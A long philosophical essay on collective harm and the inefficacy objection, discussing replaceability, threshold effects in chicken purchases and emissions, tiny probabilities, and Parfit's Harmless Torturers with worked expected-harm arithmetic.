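People often answer "it won't make a difference" by pointing to a small chance that it will. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, gives the example of aiming a revolver at someone and pulling the trigger when only one chamber is loaded. Harm is unlikely, but the risk is enough to make the act wrong. Similarly, a single vote might break a tie, and a single purchase might lead a farm to expand. Venkatesh argues that this answer fails for acts that someone else would otherwise have done, even if it works for acts with tiny effects.

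Let H be the size of the harm, p₁ its probability if a person acts, and p₀ its probability if that person refuses. The expected harm that the act adds is

H × (p₁ − p₀).

With a tiny contribution to a huge catastrophe, the difference between the probabilities may be very small, but H may be large enough to make up for it. But in George's case, another chemist is certain to do equivalent work if he refuses, so p₁ and p₀ are equal and the result is zero however large H is.

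If George's refusal reduced the total amount of research, it might keep the total below the threshold for disaster. But if another chemist would do exactly the same research, the total and the outcome would be the same wherever the threshold is. So although nobody knows where the threshold lies, George's choice can have an expected effect only if there is doubt about whether the other chemist would do the same research. Venkatesh's argument is therefore logically sound.

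The weakness of this test is that it needs certainty, which George has only because the story is written that way. If there is a 1% chance that nobody else will take the job, his acceptance raises the chance that someone does the research by one percentage point. Venkatesh accepts that George may be unsure, but suggests that other possibilities could cancel this out, since the rival might do more dangerous research and George might need the salary more. These possibilities would cancel it out exactly only by coincidence, and the balance might just as easily favour refusing. George would then have to estimate the net effect, which defenders of expected harm already ask him to do.

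Venkatesh also thinks that replacement is usually incomplete for carbon emissions. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, in which firms buy a limited number of permits to emit, one household's restraint may free permits for somebody else. But not all emissions need permits, some fossil fuel may stay in the ground, and slower emissions may do less harm. Cutting a tonne therefore probably reduces the total, but by less than a tonne. Broome's estimate of about a dollar of expected harm for a drive in an SUV would then be too high, and a driver who finds the bus a real nuisance might be justified in driving. Similarly, if a researcher's resignation removes 14.5% of one person's work, the expected benefit of resigning is roughly 14.5% of what it would be with no replacement. That may still be a large benefit, because resigning has some chance of preventing eight billion deaths.

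The excuse is stronger for companies in fierce competition. Venkatesh borrows the political theorist Iris Marion Young's account of the clothing industry. In that industry, a factory that treats its workers better loses orders to a harsher rival, and a brand that pays its factories more loses customers. The same harm continues whichever firm drops out. Venkatesh thinks this gives consequentialists a reason to look for political and collective remedies, and perhaps to revise their theory.

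Chappell is less troubled. He thinks you needn't make a pointless sacrifice if everyone else is determined to cause the harm and will certainly do so whatever you do. The fault lies with the others, and a moral theory isn't defective for taking your powerlessness into account. He would consider a theory defective if a group brought about a disaster together even though every member followed it correctly.

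That seems right when the other applicants are fanatics whom nothing would deter. But suppose all ten applicants think the research is terrible, and each is willing to take the job only because one of the others otherwise would. Whoever gets the job can truthfully say that refusing would have made no difference. Yet if all ten had rejected that excuse, nobody would have taken the job and the research would not have gone ahead.

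## A small chance of making the whole difference

The chemist George could not reduce the expected harm by refusing, because someone else was certain to do the same research. With many collective harms, though, nobody will take your place if you refuse. You don't know how close the total already is to a threshold. Most contributions do nothing and a few do a great deal, and you can't tell beforehand which kind yours will be.

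Suppose that every k-th act sets off a harm of size H, and that you have no idea how many people have acted since the last time. You are equally likely to be at any of the k places in the cycle, and only one of them sets off the harm. The expected harm of your act is therefore

(1/k) × H + ((k − 1)/k) × 0 = H/k.

If every thousandth act kills a thousand people, each act has an expected harm of one death, although 999 acts in every thousand kill nobody.

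### Twenty-five chickens to a crate

In the best-known worked example, from the philosopher Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), a supermarket butcher sells chickens from factory farms and orders another crate of 25 each time he has sold 25. One customer in 25 therefore causes the farm to raise and kill 25 more chickens, and the other 24 have no effect. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1/25 chance of adding 25 chickens, which averages one chicken per purchase, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken after each sale. The customer doesn't need to know the size of the crate, because if the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, each purchase has a 1/T chance of adding T chickens. Kagan assumes that the chicken suffers more than the diner enjoys the meal, so he concludes that people shouldn't buy it.

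Kagan then corrects a detail by noting that a purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If 67 people buy a chicken, none of them makes a difference, not even the fiftieth. If that customer had walked past, the next one would have become the fiftieth, and the butcher would still have ordered two crates. If 150 people buy a chicken, all of them make a difference, because with 149 sales the butcher would have ordered five crates instead of six. A customer with no information about the total should think there is a 1/25 chance that it is a multiple of 25, so the expected effect of buying is still one chicken.

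This is also the average number of chickens per purchase. The butcher's orders keep pace with his sales, so over a long period each sale adds one chicken on average, and a customer who doesn't know where in the period they are can only expect that average. But the share-of-the-total view still gives the wrong answer for both days. On the day with 67 sales, the butcher orders 50 chickens, so each customer's equal share is about three quarters of a chicken, while the difference each one makes is zero. On the day with 150 sales, each share is one chicken and each difference is 25.

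They are also wrong for a customer who has better information. Kagan imagines the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption phoning the customer with proof that exactly 66 other chickens will be sold today. Buying one more would then have zero expected harm, and Kagan accepts that it wouldn't be wrong unless it encouraged other people. The call doesn't change the customer's share, which is still about three quarters of a chicken.

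### Taking small chances seriously

A chance of 1 in 25 isn't very small. Parfit's chapter *Five Mistakes In Moral Mathematics* considers a chance of 1 in 100 million, one estimate of how likely a single vote was to decide an American presidential election in a large, closely fought state. There were then about 200 million Americans. If electing the better candidate would benefit the average American by b, the expected benefit of one vote is 200 million × b ÷ 100 million = 2b. So voting is worthwhile for an altruist if b is more than half the burden of voting.

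Parfit gives two reasons why his nuclear engineers are wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million risk: many lives are at stake, and the risk is repeated many times. Suppose that each important component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically. Engineers who ignored all risks of that size would ignore the risk from every component. But a country with 100 reactors, each with 1,000 such components, would run that risk 100,000 times a day and should expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

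People do seem to ignore such chances. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (Lewis, Srna and colleagues, 2024) found that people often think an action is worthwhile for a group but not for one person, even when the expected ratio of costs to benefits is the same. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell calls treating a tiny chance as no chance the "rounding to zero fallacy". If Lewis and colleagues are right, the feeling that one person can't make a difference is poor evidence that the chance is negligible.

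### When one in k is a bad estimate

The argument's weak step is from "I don't know where the threshold is" to "my chance is 1/k", because people usually know something about how close the threshold is. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, describes Richard, who makes paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour to burn in a stove. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. The 18,001st sale would add 5,000 shirts, so by the reasoning about chickens, one purchase should add 1/5,000 × 5,000 = 1 shirt. But a customer who knows that sales are nowhere near 18,000 also knows that their chance of triggering the extra printing is far below 1/5,000.

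As a rough estimate, suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, so that about 95% of months fall in Richard's usual range. The chance that other people buy exactly 18,000 shirts is then about 1 in 80 billion, and one more purchase adds about 0.00000006 of a shirt on average. The estimate of one shirt was about 16 million times too high.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains are similar because they have buffers. For example, a supermarket sells its out-of-date meat to a dog food plant, and ranchers facing bad prices may feed their cattle less instead of breeding fewer. Each stage can absorb a small change before it reaches the farm. Budolfson concludes that the chance of making a difference depends less on how many people are involved than on how far the total is from the nearest tipping point. If we have good reason to think the tipping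 point is far away, the expected harm can be much closer to zero than to the average harm.

But a probability of 1 in 80 billion is only as good as the bell curve it came from. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes this point about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the safety argument is sound, then

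P(X) ≥ P(X | not A) × P(not A).

So the risk is at least the chance that the argument is wrong multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this month is unusual, perhaps because a celebrity has worn the shirt, and that in such a month any total from 10,000 to 20,000 is equally likely. The chance of exactly 18,000 other sales is then at least 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one in a million, and a purchase adds about 0.005 of a shirt. That is only a two-hundredth of the average, but it is about 80,000 times the earlier figure.

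### How much do buffers matter?

Hedden replies in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers mostly move thresholds further apart rather than removing them, so each threshold is less likely to be crossed but has a larger effect when it is. We can reach a verdict on Richard's case because we know both his threshold and his usual sales. Nobody knows either figure for the world's chickens, especially over the long run, when lower profits may lead some farmers to give up and others not to start. Hedden adds that a purchase can be wrong even if its expected effect is much smaller than one chicken. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, it is still wrong to make a purchase that adds a hundredth of a chicken in expectation.

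Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, agree with Budolfson that nothing guarantees a chance of 1/k, and start instead from evidence about markets. On one economic estimate, if Americans bought a million more chickens, scattered around the country, farms would produce about 760,000 more. That total is the sum of the effects of the first extra purchase, the second and so on, so the average effect is 0.76 of a chicken and the purchases can't all have negligible effects. Your purchase could still have an unusually small effect, but a million purchases in a week is fewer than three per supermarket, and it would be strange if extra sales spread so thinly, most of them in distant towns, greatly changed the effect of yours.

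Their other argument allows production to respond in large jumps. Even then, a shopper doesn't know the national total precisely enough to be sure that one more purchase won't trigger a jump. If the shopper expects about 9.6 billion sales in a year, with a standard deviation of 10 million, one purchase adds at least 0.68 of a chicken to production on average, on their assumptions. Isaacs and colleagues also point out that waste doesn't always absorb changes in demand. A shop that always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell wastes many of them, but it still orders one more whenever its expected sales rise by one.

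Chappell objects in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that buffers protect a threshold only if people's behaviour is predictable, and a movement urging everyone to change makes it less predictable. He also argues, in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), that the best reasons for one person not to bother are equally reasons for the group not to. If a thousand people giving up chicken wouldn't get through the buffer, they have no more reason to do it than one person does. That seems right for a group that is too small, but a larger group can go well past the threshold. If 4,000 extra customers each bought one of Richard's shirts in an ordinary month, they would push sales to about 19,000 and cause him to print 5,000 more, although no single purchase would have mattered.

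For chickens, the market evidence makes it hard to believe that the expected effect is close to zero. But Hedden lists exceptions, where consequentialism may not condemn the harmful act. A voter who has seen the polls in a lopsided election may know that one vote has almost no chance of mattering. A producer might keep the threshold far from demand, as Richard does. In a third case, infinitely many people each have a switch, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many flip theirs. One more flip can't turn a finite number of flips into an infinite number, so each person's chance of making the difference is exactly zero.

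Hedden's last exception involves outcomes that are "on a par", meaning that neither is better than the other but they aren't equally good. A long series of outcomes might then end much worse than it began, even though no outcome is worse than the one before it, so no act is a trigger. Hedden thinks a suitable theory of choice can still forbid the acts in that case, but multiplying a harm by the chance of triggering it won't rule them out.

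### Too lenient or too strict

Nefsky thinks judging acts by their expected harm leads to wrong conclusions even when we can work out the probabilities. In a passage Chappell quotes, she separates cases with a tiny chance of a large effect from cases with a chance of only a tiny effect. For the first kind she relies on Budolfson. For the second, she imagines a thousand torturers who each flip a switch that slightly increases the same victim's pain. On average each flip adds a fifth of a barely perceptible difference, and each torturer gets something pleasant in return, such as a back massage. Every flip seems permissible if we judge it by its expected harm, even though the torturers together torture someone.

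Chappell replies that a tiny pain may be a serious harm if it lasts for decades. And if each massage outweighs the pain its switch adds, the thousand massages together outweigh the torture. Many people would find that conclusion monstrous because it adds up small pleasures to justify one person's agony. They would object just as strongly if a single torturer flipped all thousand switches to entertain a crowd.

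Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* presents a different dilemma. Ms. Lavish drives her SUV for fun every Sunday, often flies away for the weekend and heats an indoor pool. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat, rarely travels and occasionally drives an old car to the woods to hike. Suppose that one of Green's drives produces the same emissions and the same pleasure as one of Lavish's. The two drives then have the same expected harm and benefit, so either both are wrong or neither is. If neither is wrong, Lavish can apparently go on as she likes. If both are, Green isn't allowed to drive to her hikes, which Nefsky finds far too strict. She thinks our duty is to keep our emissions low enough over time, which Green does and Lavish doesn't.

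Nefsky says it would be reasonable to forbid Green's trip if each drive had a fairly high chance of doing substantial harm. But on Parfit's arithmetic, a tiny chance of an enormous harm can count the same as a high chance of a moderate one. So the disagreement is partly about whether a small chance of harm should count for less than the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. A duty to keep a total low also suits emissions better than risks that might end everything, because it is harder to say how low those risks would have to be.

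### Rounding down to zero

Some philosophers think we should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. They are responding to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a little money. He is almost certainly lying, but if you assign any probability above zero to his telling the truth, he can promise enough days to make paying the better bet. If you ignore probabilities below some cut-off, you can refuse to pay.

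Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that such a rule can lead to disaster when everyone adopts it. An asteroid is heading for the Earth, and many defence stations can each fire at it, at a small cost and with a tiny chance of success. Say there are 500,000 stations, each with an independent chance of 1 in 100,000. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. But if each crew ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, no one fires and the asteroid hits. The rule can fail in the same way for harmful acts. If 500,000 people each did something with an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of starting a deadly pandemic, a pandemic would be almost certain, even though each person following the rule would have ignored their own risk.

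Kosonen considers requiring people to take others' choices into account and ask whether everyone together has more than a negligible chance of making a difference. They might lower the cut-off for negligible chances until cases like the asteroid no longer arise, or assess all the choices as if one person faced them in turn. Either way, the crews should fire. The stranger still gets nothing, because he either has magical powers or he doesn't, so the chance that anyone benefits stays tiny however many people pay him. But it isn't obvious why the group's chance should matter to someone who cares only about outcomes and controls only their own act. If the crews reject the requirement and keep the cut-off, though, they don't fire and the asteroid hits.

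*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's mugging isn't really relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. That is a fair defense of the industry's critics, but it concerns the chance that the disaster happens, and one contributor's chance of changing the outcome may still be tiny. This chance differs from the one the stranger offers in Pascal's mugging, because it is a small part of a large risk that many people create together.

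### A disaster that can happen only once

Someone who buys a chicken every week for twenty years makes about a thousand purchases, and in Kagan's shop they will probably add roughly a thousand chickens. Over many choices, actual results tend to approach expected ones, which is one reason to take expected harm seriously. But extinction can happen only once, so its results can't average out over many cases. Kosonen adds that the long-run argument shows only that maximising expected value is very likely to be the best policy over many gambles, and only for some kinds of gamble.

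Another argument doesn't depend on repetition. Anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions will choose as if maximising an expected value. One condition is that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a one-in-ten chance of X to a one-in-ten chance of Y, if the gambles are otherwise identical. These conditions apply to single choices, though people dispute some of them. Parfit's point about high stakes doesn't depend on repetition either, because it concerns how many people a single act endangers.

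The formula H/k is harder to apply here because there is no cycle. If there is only one threshold, your chance of making the difference is the probability that everyone else's contributions stop exactly one short of it. If 100,000 people contribute and you think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 90,000 and 110,000, your chance is about 1 in 20,000, so your expected harm is five times an equal share. If you are certain that the threshold is above 200,000, your expected harm is zero.

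Elections show how much the expected harm of a single act can vary. In *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, Nye imagines a presidential candidate called Kang, an evil alien who will enslave and torture all 326 million US citizens if he wins, and who pays $50 to anyone who votes for him. An average vote has about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, so the expected harm of voting for Kang is about 5.4 times what one victim would suffer. In Wyoming, where Nye puts the chance at 1 in 30 billion, the expected harm is about a hundredth of what one victim would suffer. The estimates differ by a factor of 500, but $50 is a terrible reason to vote for Kang in either case.

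When nobody can locate the threshold, it may be easier to consider a larger group, as Isaacs and colleagues do. Let H be the harm of the disaster and P(n) its probability with n contributors. One more contributor adds an expected harm of H × [P(n + 1) − P(n)], and m more add a total of H × [P(n + m) − P(n)]. So if a thousand extra people would raise the probability from 10% to 11%, each adds an average of 1 in 100,000, wherever the threshold is. But P is hard to estimate. Economists can observe how farms respond to changes in demand, but nobody has a series of extinctions to study. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and that people who must choose often have to rely on rough expert judgement.

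The size of the harm may also need adjusting. Nefsky reports Budolfson's argument that if your drive pushes the atmosphere past some threshold, someone else's would have done so an instant later. But emissions might peak exactly at the threshold, in which case every drive was needed to reach it. Research accumulates similarly, so a resignation would prevent the disaster, rather than only delay it, if the work then stopped just short of the threshold. An estimate of the expected deaths per AI researcher would therefore have to include the chance that something stops the work in time.

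All these figures apply to people who choose without knowing where the threshold is. If we learned after a one-off disaster where it had been, we would see that each contributor had made either the whole difference or none, never one part in 100,000. They may all have taken a risk and changed nothing. Kagan leaves open exactly what kind of condemnation such an act deserves.

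## Effects too small for anyone to notice

An act has expected harm only if at least one act in the series makes things worse. Most chicken purchases may change nothing, but now and then one leads to an order for another crate. Parfit devised a case in which no single act seems to make things worse, so each contributor's expected harm comes out at zero.

Parfit begins with what he calls the Bad Old Days. A thousand torturers have one victim each, and every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the difference any single turn makes, but by the end is in severe pain. (Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 11*, spaces the turns ten seconds apart.) Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still gets a thousand turns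 and suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers, and thinks each of them acts just as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days.

Parfit adapted the kinder counterpart, the Drops of Water, from Glover. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert with intensely painful thirst. A thousand altruists each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will share it equally among the men. One pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. A man with nothing to drink might notice even that, so Parfit supposes that a hundred altruists have already poured. After that, nobody can notice the effect of any one pint, and each of the other 900 altruists can argue that adding theirs would relieve no one. No man would go without if one altruist stayed away, so it doesn't answer them to say that each pint amounts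 to a full drink for one man.

Parfit sets aside cases where the victim notices the harm but not its cause, such as a dose of radiation that gives someone cancer years later. In his example of thirsty men in the desert, he assumes that the water affects only their thirst and not their health, because relief from suffering is the kind of benefit that people are most inclined to say must be noticeable.

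Each of these claims about the torturers is plausible, but they can't all be true:

1. Each victim is in severe pain after a thousand turns, and in only mild pain before the first.
2. However many turns there have been, the victim can't notice the difference that one more makes.
3. Pain doesn't get worse unless the person in pain can notice the difference.
4. If pain is no worse after each turn than it was before that turn, it is no worse after the last turn than before the first.
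5. Pressing the button is wrong only if that press makes somebody's pain worse.
6. Each torturer acts wrongly.

Claims 2 and 3 imply that no press makes anybody's pain worse. This contradicts 1 if we add 4, and 6 if we add 5. Giving up either 2 or 3 removes both contradictions. Giving up 4 removes only the first, and we would still have to explain what the torturers do wrong. We could also give up 6 and conclude that none of the thousand torturers acts wrongly, but few people want to do that.

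### Pain that gets worse unnoticed

Parfit rejects premise 3. He thinks pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more or has a stronger desire for it to stop. Someone could mind a pain slightly more without being able to tell. People make small mistakes in reporting many other experiences, and Parfit sees no reason why they couldn't also be wrong about this one. On his view, each press makes a thousand people suffer slightly more, and the increases add up to as much suffering as each torturer used to inflict on one person.

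Kagan allows that some harms might be imperceptible, if there is more to a good life than how it feels. But pain is bad because of how it feels. An extra turn of the switch increases the current and may make the victim's nerves fire faster, but if the victim feels no different, Kagan doubts that there is any more pain.

In another of Parfit's examples, the Single Torturer, only one torturer turns up for work one morning. The victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, about as bad as after 500 turns. He presses his button once, with the same effect as the 501st turn on an ordinary day. If the Harmless Torturers act wrongly because each press adds a great sum of suffering, the Single Torturer does too. Parfit is inclined to think that he does act wrongly, but knows many people who disagree. He therefore prefers not to rest the whole case on unnoticed pain, and offers those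 who disagree a different explanation, the set-of-acts principle. Under this principle, premise 5 is false, and each Harmless Torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group who together cause great suffering.

### Does some turn of the switch feel different?

Kagan rejects premise 2. He imagines asking a victim "are you in pain?" at different settings of the machine. At setting 0 the answer is no. If setting 1 feels exactly the same, the answer there must also be no, and likewise at setting 2, and so on up to setting 1,000, where the victim is in agony and obviously says yes. So the answer must change somewhere, and at that point two neighbouring settings must feel different. (The question is what the victim would say at each setting, not what he says after sitting through all the earlier ones, since pain can become harder to bear merely by going on.)

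The change may be as small as a confident "no" becoming slightly hesitant, or the victim reporting mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. Kagan admits that someone who compared the two settings directly could miss the difference. It might show up only when each is compared with a third setting, if setting 66 feels the same as setting 0 and setting 67 doesn't. Kagan is therefore closer to Parfit than he first appears. Both think one turn of the switch can change what the victim feels without the victim noticing, and they differ mainly over whether to call the change perceptible.

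Spiekermann credits Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy with a related 1997 argument that uses probabilities. For example, suppose the chance that a victim reports pain rises from 0 to 100% over the thousand settings. Each turn then raises that chance by an average of a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody could detect in a single trial but which would be detectable over enough trials.

Nefsky's 2011 reply to Kagan compares his reasoning to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet removing enough of them doesn't. Barnett's *No Free Lunch* separates the two versions of Kagan's argument that Nefsky attacks. In the first, if no turn added any pain, there would be no added pain at the end. That is absurd, so some turn must add pain. Nefsky objects that this treats a well-known paradox as a simple proof that vague boundaries don't exist.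 By the same reasoning, there must be one hair whose loss makes a man bald, which many philosophers deny. The second version relies on what the victim says. His answer must change at some point, but Nefsky asks why that should be a perfect guide to a change in what he feels.

Spiekermann makes a similar objection. The victim might say at every setting that it feels just like the one before, and at one of them he might also start saying that he is in pain. Spiekermann thinks the victim need not be mistaken. People may be unable to tell each shade of paint in a series from the next and still notice that the green they started with has become orange. So he rejects premise 4, at least for how pains feel, because the first and last settings may feel different even if each setting feels the same as the next.

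The philosopher Theron Pummer discusses these cases in *Vagueness and Making a Difference* (Practical Ethics). He is somewhat sympathetic to epistemicism, the view that vagueness is only ignorance. On this view, one particular hair makes the difference between bald and not bald, although we can't know which, and one particular turn of the switch increases the pain. Because epistemicism is controversial, Pummer also suggests that we may have reason to avoid an act when there is no fact of the matter about whether it makes things worse.

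Chappell, commenting on Pummer's post, replies that if one experience feels exactly like a second, and the second feels exactly like a third, then the first must feel exactly like the third. Settings 0 and 1,000 feel different, so at least one pair of neighbouring settings must feel different too. On his view, being unable to tell two settings apart doesn't mean that they feel the same. He also thinks that vagueness comes from our words. There may be no exact point at which an outcome becomes a "catastrophe", but each increase in temperature still has definite effects on people. His earlier post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) holds that philosophers always misdescribe these cases, because either many of the acts make very small differences or a few make large ones.

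This answers much of Nefsky's objection. Kagan needs only the claim that the difference between mild pain and agony consists of smaller differences, and a man can lose hair steadily even if no single hair makes him bald. The comparison with baldness would count heavily against Kagan if he had to find the turn at which the victim starts to be "in pain", but he doesn't. Spiekermann could still insist that two feelings being the same just means that the person who has them can't tell them apart, and the argument about settings 0 and 1,000 won't persuade anyone who is sure of that.

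### Taking one drop from each canteen

Barnett tries to make his argument without any series of reports. He uses Nefsky's larger version of the desert case, with 10,000 travellers and pints of 10,000 drops, and tests the principle that one drop more or less can never change how much anyone suffers, without asking whether the difference is perceptible. He argues against the conclusion that people draw from premises 2 and 3 together, so he can leave open which of the two is false.

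Suppose there are only 5,000 pints of water to share, and somebody finds a distribution that relieves at least as much suffering as any other could. No canteen holds more than a pint, so at least 5,000 travellers have some water. If we take one drop from each of them, the principle implies that nobody suffers more. The drops add up to at least half a pint, and giving this to a traveller who needs it makes the distribution better, which contradicts the assumption that no better one was possible. Barnett concedes that a defender of the principle can avoid the contradiction by saying that suffering is too imprecise for there to be a best distribution.

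His second argument avoids this. The travellers find a staircase with 10,000 steps and a canteen on each. The first canteen holds one drop, the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. One traveller stands on each step. Before they drink, the woman at the bottom proposes that everybody else move down one step while she goes to the top. The others lose a drop each, which supposedly makes no difference to them, and she gains almost a pint, so the move should reduce the total suffering. But one traveller still drinks from each canteen. If the travellers are perfect clones who feel thirst identically, it is hard to see how the total could have changed.

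They could also make the same move 10,000 times. Each move would be an improvement according to the principle, yet everyone would end up on the step where they started.

Barnett concludes that one drop can make a difference to someone's suffering, so an altruist has a straightforward reason to add a pint, because the travellers will suffer more without it. His argument assumes only that total suffering falls if one person suffers much less and nobody else suffers more. A philosopher who has already given up premise 4 might accept the endless improvements, but that means accepting a circle of outcomes each better than the last, which is much stranger than accepting that people can't always tell two shades of green apart.

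### The average press

We can also use the staircase to estimate how much one drop matters. If the move leaves total suffering unchanged, the total harm to the 9,999 people who each lose a drop equals the benefit to the woman who gains 9,999 drops. On average, then, losing one drop does 1/9,999 as much harm as her gain does good.

The same calculation works for the torturers if we can put numbers on pain. Let h(n) be one victim's pain after n turns, and let T be the difference between severe pain and the mild pain at the start. The increases from each turn must add up to the whole:

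[h(1) − h(0)] + [h(2) − h(1)] + … + [h(1,000) − h(999)] = h(1,000) − h(0) = T.

So an average turn adds T/1,000 to one victim's pain. Each press turns the switch for a thousand victims, and therefore adds an average of

1,000 × T/1,000 = T,

which is as much suffering as a torturer inflicted on a single victim in the Bad Old Days.

But a particular press may not be average. A torturer who knows that the other 999 will all press is choosing between 999 turns and 1,000, and for any one victim that last turn might add nothing. This is less of an excuse when there are a thousand victims. Suppose each victim's pain rises in 50 jumps of T/50, at turns that differ randomly from one victim to the next. Any given press will then set off a jump in about 50 victims and add about 50 × T/50 = T. This estimate is too high for the last few presses if pain levels off as the current rises. Even so, a torturer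 who claims that his own press was harmless has to explain why none of his thousand victims was at a point where one more turn would increase the pain.

### Counting risk as harm

In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1987), Kristin Shrader-Frechette agreed with Parfit that we shouldn't ignore tiny effects on large numbers of people, but thought his reasons were poor. She identified three arguments in his discussion: that people can be mistaken about how bad their pain is, so it can get worse without their noticing; that we can appeal to the total effect of what each torturer in his example does; and that if there are imperceptible harms, we can explain very simply why the torturers act wrongly.

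About the first, she asks how we could know that "at least as bad as" is transitive for pains if people can be wrong about the pains they are comparing. She argues that we can't check whether people use the phrase consistently unless we have an independent way of knowing what they are comparing. Parfit could answer that people misjudge lengths too, and nobody concludes that "at least as long as" isn't transitive. But we can check lengths with a ruler, and he has no comparable way to measure pain.

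She largely leaves criticism of the total effects to the philosopher Bart Gruzalski, but she objects to holding people responsible for harms that depend on what others do, because those people can always say that the other acts haven't happened or aren't likely to. She cites the roughly 400,000 American servicemen whom nuclear weapons tests exposed to fallout between 1951 and 1962. By her account, the government denied responsibility, arguing that the many other exposures needed to cause perceptible injury had not occurred. Thousands of veterans or their survivors had made claims, and courts had awarded benefits to ten men.

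Most of her paper concerns the third argument. She thinks Parfit's explanation is simple only because his cases are simple. He stipulates which acts cause the suffering, whereas regulators seldom know which of thousands of chemicals caused a given cancer. He treats pain as the test of harm, although people's health or interests can be damaged without their feeling anything. (If humanity lost control to AI gradually, much of the harm might be of that kind.) He also sorts acts into those that harm people and those that don't, leaving out acts that raise the risk of harm.

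Her alternative is to count an increase in risk as a harm in itself. Radiation experts of the time estimated that one rad, a unit of absorbed radiation, raised a person's risk of cancer by about 0.0002. Exposing 5,000 people to one rad each would therefore cause about one extra cancer, even if none of them felt the exposure. The Harmless Torturers would similarly harm their victims by bringing them closer to the point at which the next jolt hurts. This view rejects premise 5, because a press could be wrong without making anyone's pain worse.

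This works well for radiation and pesticides, where somebody eventually gets cancer, but less well for the torturers. If premise 2 is true, no later jolt hurts or is even noticed, so it is unclear what the victims are at greater risk of. The last torturer to press also can't be preparing the way for a later press. Shrader-Frechette expects Parfit to reply that anyone who keeps premise 3 must give up premise 4. She answers that little would be lost, because transitivity is in doubt only for a few words, such as "red" and "painful", which have no standard example to compare things with. That is reassuring for a regulator, but the torturers' case depends on the word "painful".

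Spiekermann's own proposal avoids part of this difficulty by assessing presses in small groups. Suppose a victim never notices one extra turn but always notices two. Each press then belongs to pairs that make a noticeable difference. If other people's choices are still open, there is some chance that both members of a pair will press and some chance that neither will, and Spiekermann counts each press as adding to the pair's expected harm. A torturer who arrives after 999 others have already pressed can no longer form such a pair, so on this view his press is permissible. Spiekermann accepts this result, although it makes the permissibility of the last torturer's press depend on whether the others have already acted.

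### A thousand small harms or one large one

Even if the presses do add up to T, they might not be as wrong as torturing one person. Edmonds asks whether turning one victim's dial from zero to 1,000 is really no worse than turning a thousand victims' dials from zero to one. In another of his examples, an engineer trapped under a transmitter is suffering repeated electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for billions of viewers for half an hour. Most people think we should rescue him, however many viewers there are, which suggests that small losses to many people don't simply add up to outweigh a large one.

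Each viewer loses only half an hour of football, but each of the torturers' victims ends up in agony because the small harms from a thousand different people all fall on him. If the thousand dials were turned only from zero to one, everybody would be fairly comfortable.

*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) sets out Parfit's more general argument against always putting one large benefit ahead of many small ones. Suppose we ought to give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute. If we face this choice once for each of a million people and choose the year every time, each person gains one year (525,600 minutes) but misses out on 999,999 minutes. Everyone's life is about 329 days shorter than if we had chosen the minutes every time. The torture case has the same structure, since each press seems trivial to any victim but a thousand of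 them are unbearable.

Many people feel that giving one traveller a pint matters more than giving 10,000 travellers a drop each, even if both relieve the same amount of suffering. Barnett addresses this with his staircase, where the canteen on each step holds a drop more than the one below. The travellers stand in alphabetical order, with Zoe at the bottom, where the canteen is empty. Moving her to the top and everyone else down a step gives her a pint and takes a drop from each of the others. If concentrated help matters more, we ought to move her, even though the result is the same staircase with the same number of people on it.

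A theory by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve supports moving Zoe to the top. Roughly, a small claim counts against a large one only if the person with the small claim could permissibly put it first. Nobody may take a drop for herself if somebody else would lose a pint as a result, so the other travellers' claims don't count against Zoe's, however many there are. The problem, Barnett notes, is that if we were free to choose any arrangement of the travellers, moving Zoe to the top would no longer be better than leaving them in alphabetical order. He leaves open whether concentrated help matters more.

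### Killing a torturer in self-defence

One way to test how wrong it can be to harm many people slightly is to ask how much force someone could permissibly use to stop it. McMahan describes the usual limits in *Liability, Proportionality, and the Number of Aggressors*. If the only way to avoid a wrongful and painful pinch is to kill the person pinching you, you have to put up with it, because killing them would be out of proportion to the harm they are responsible for threatening.

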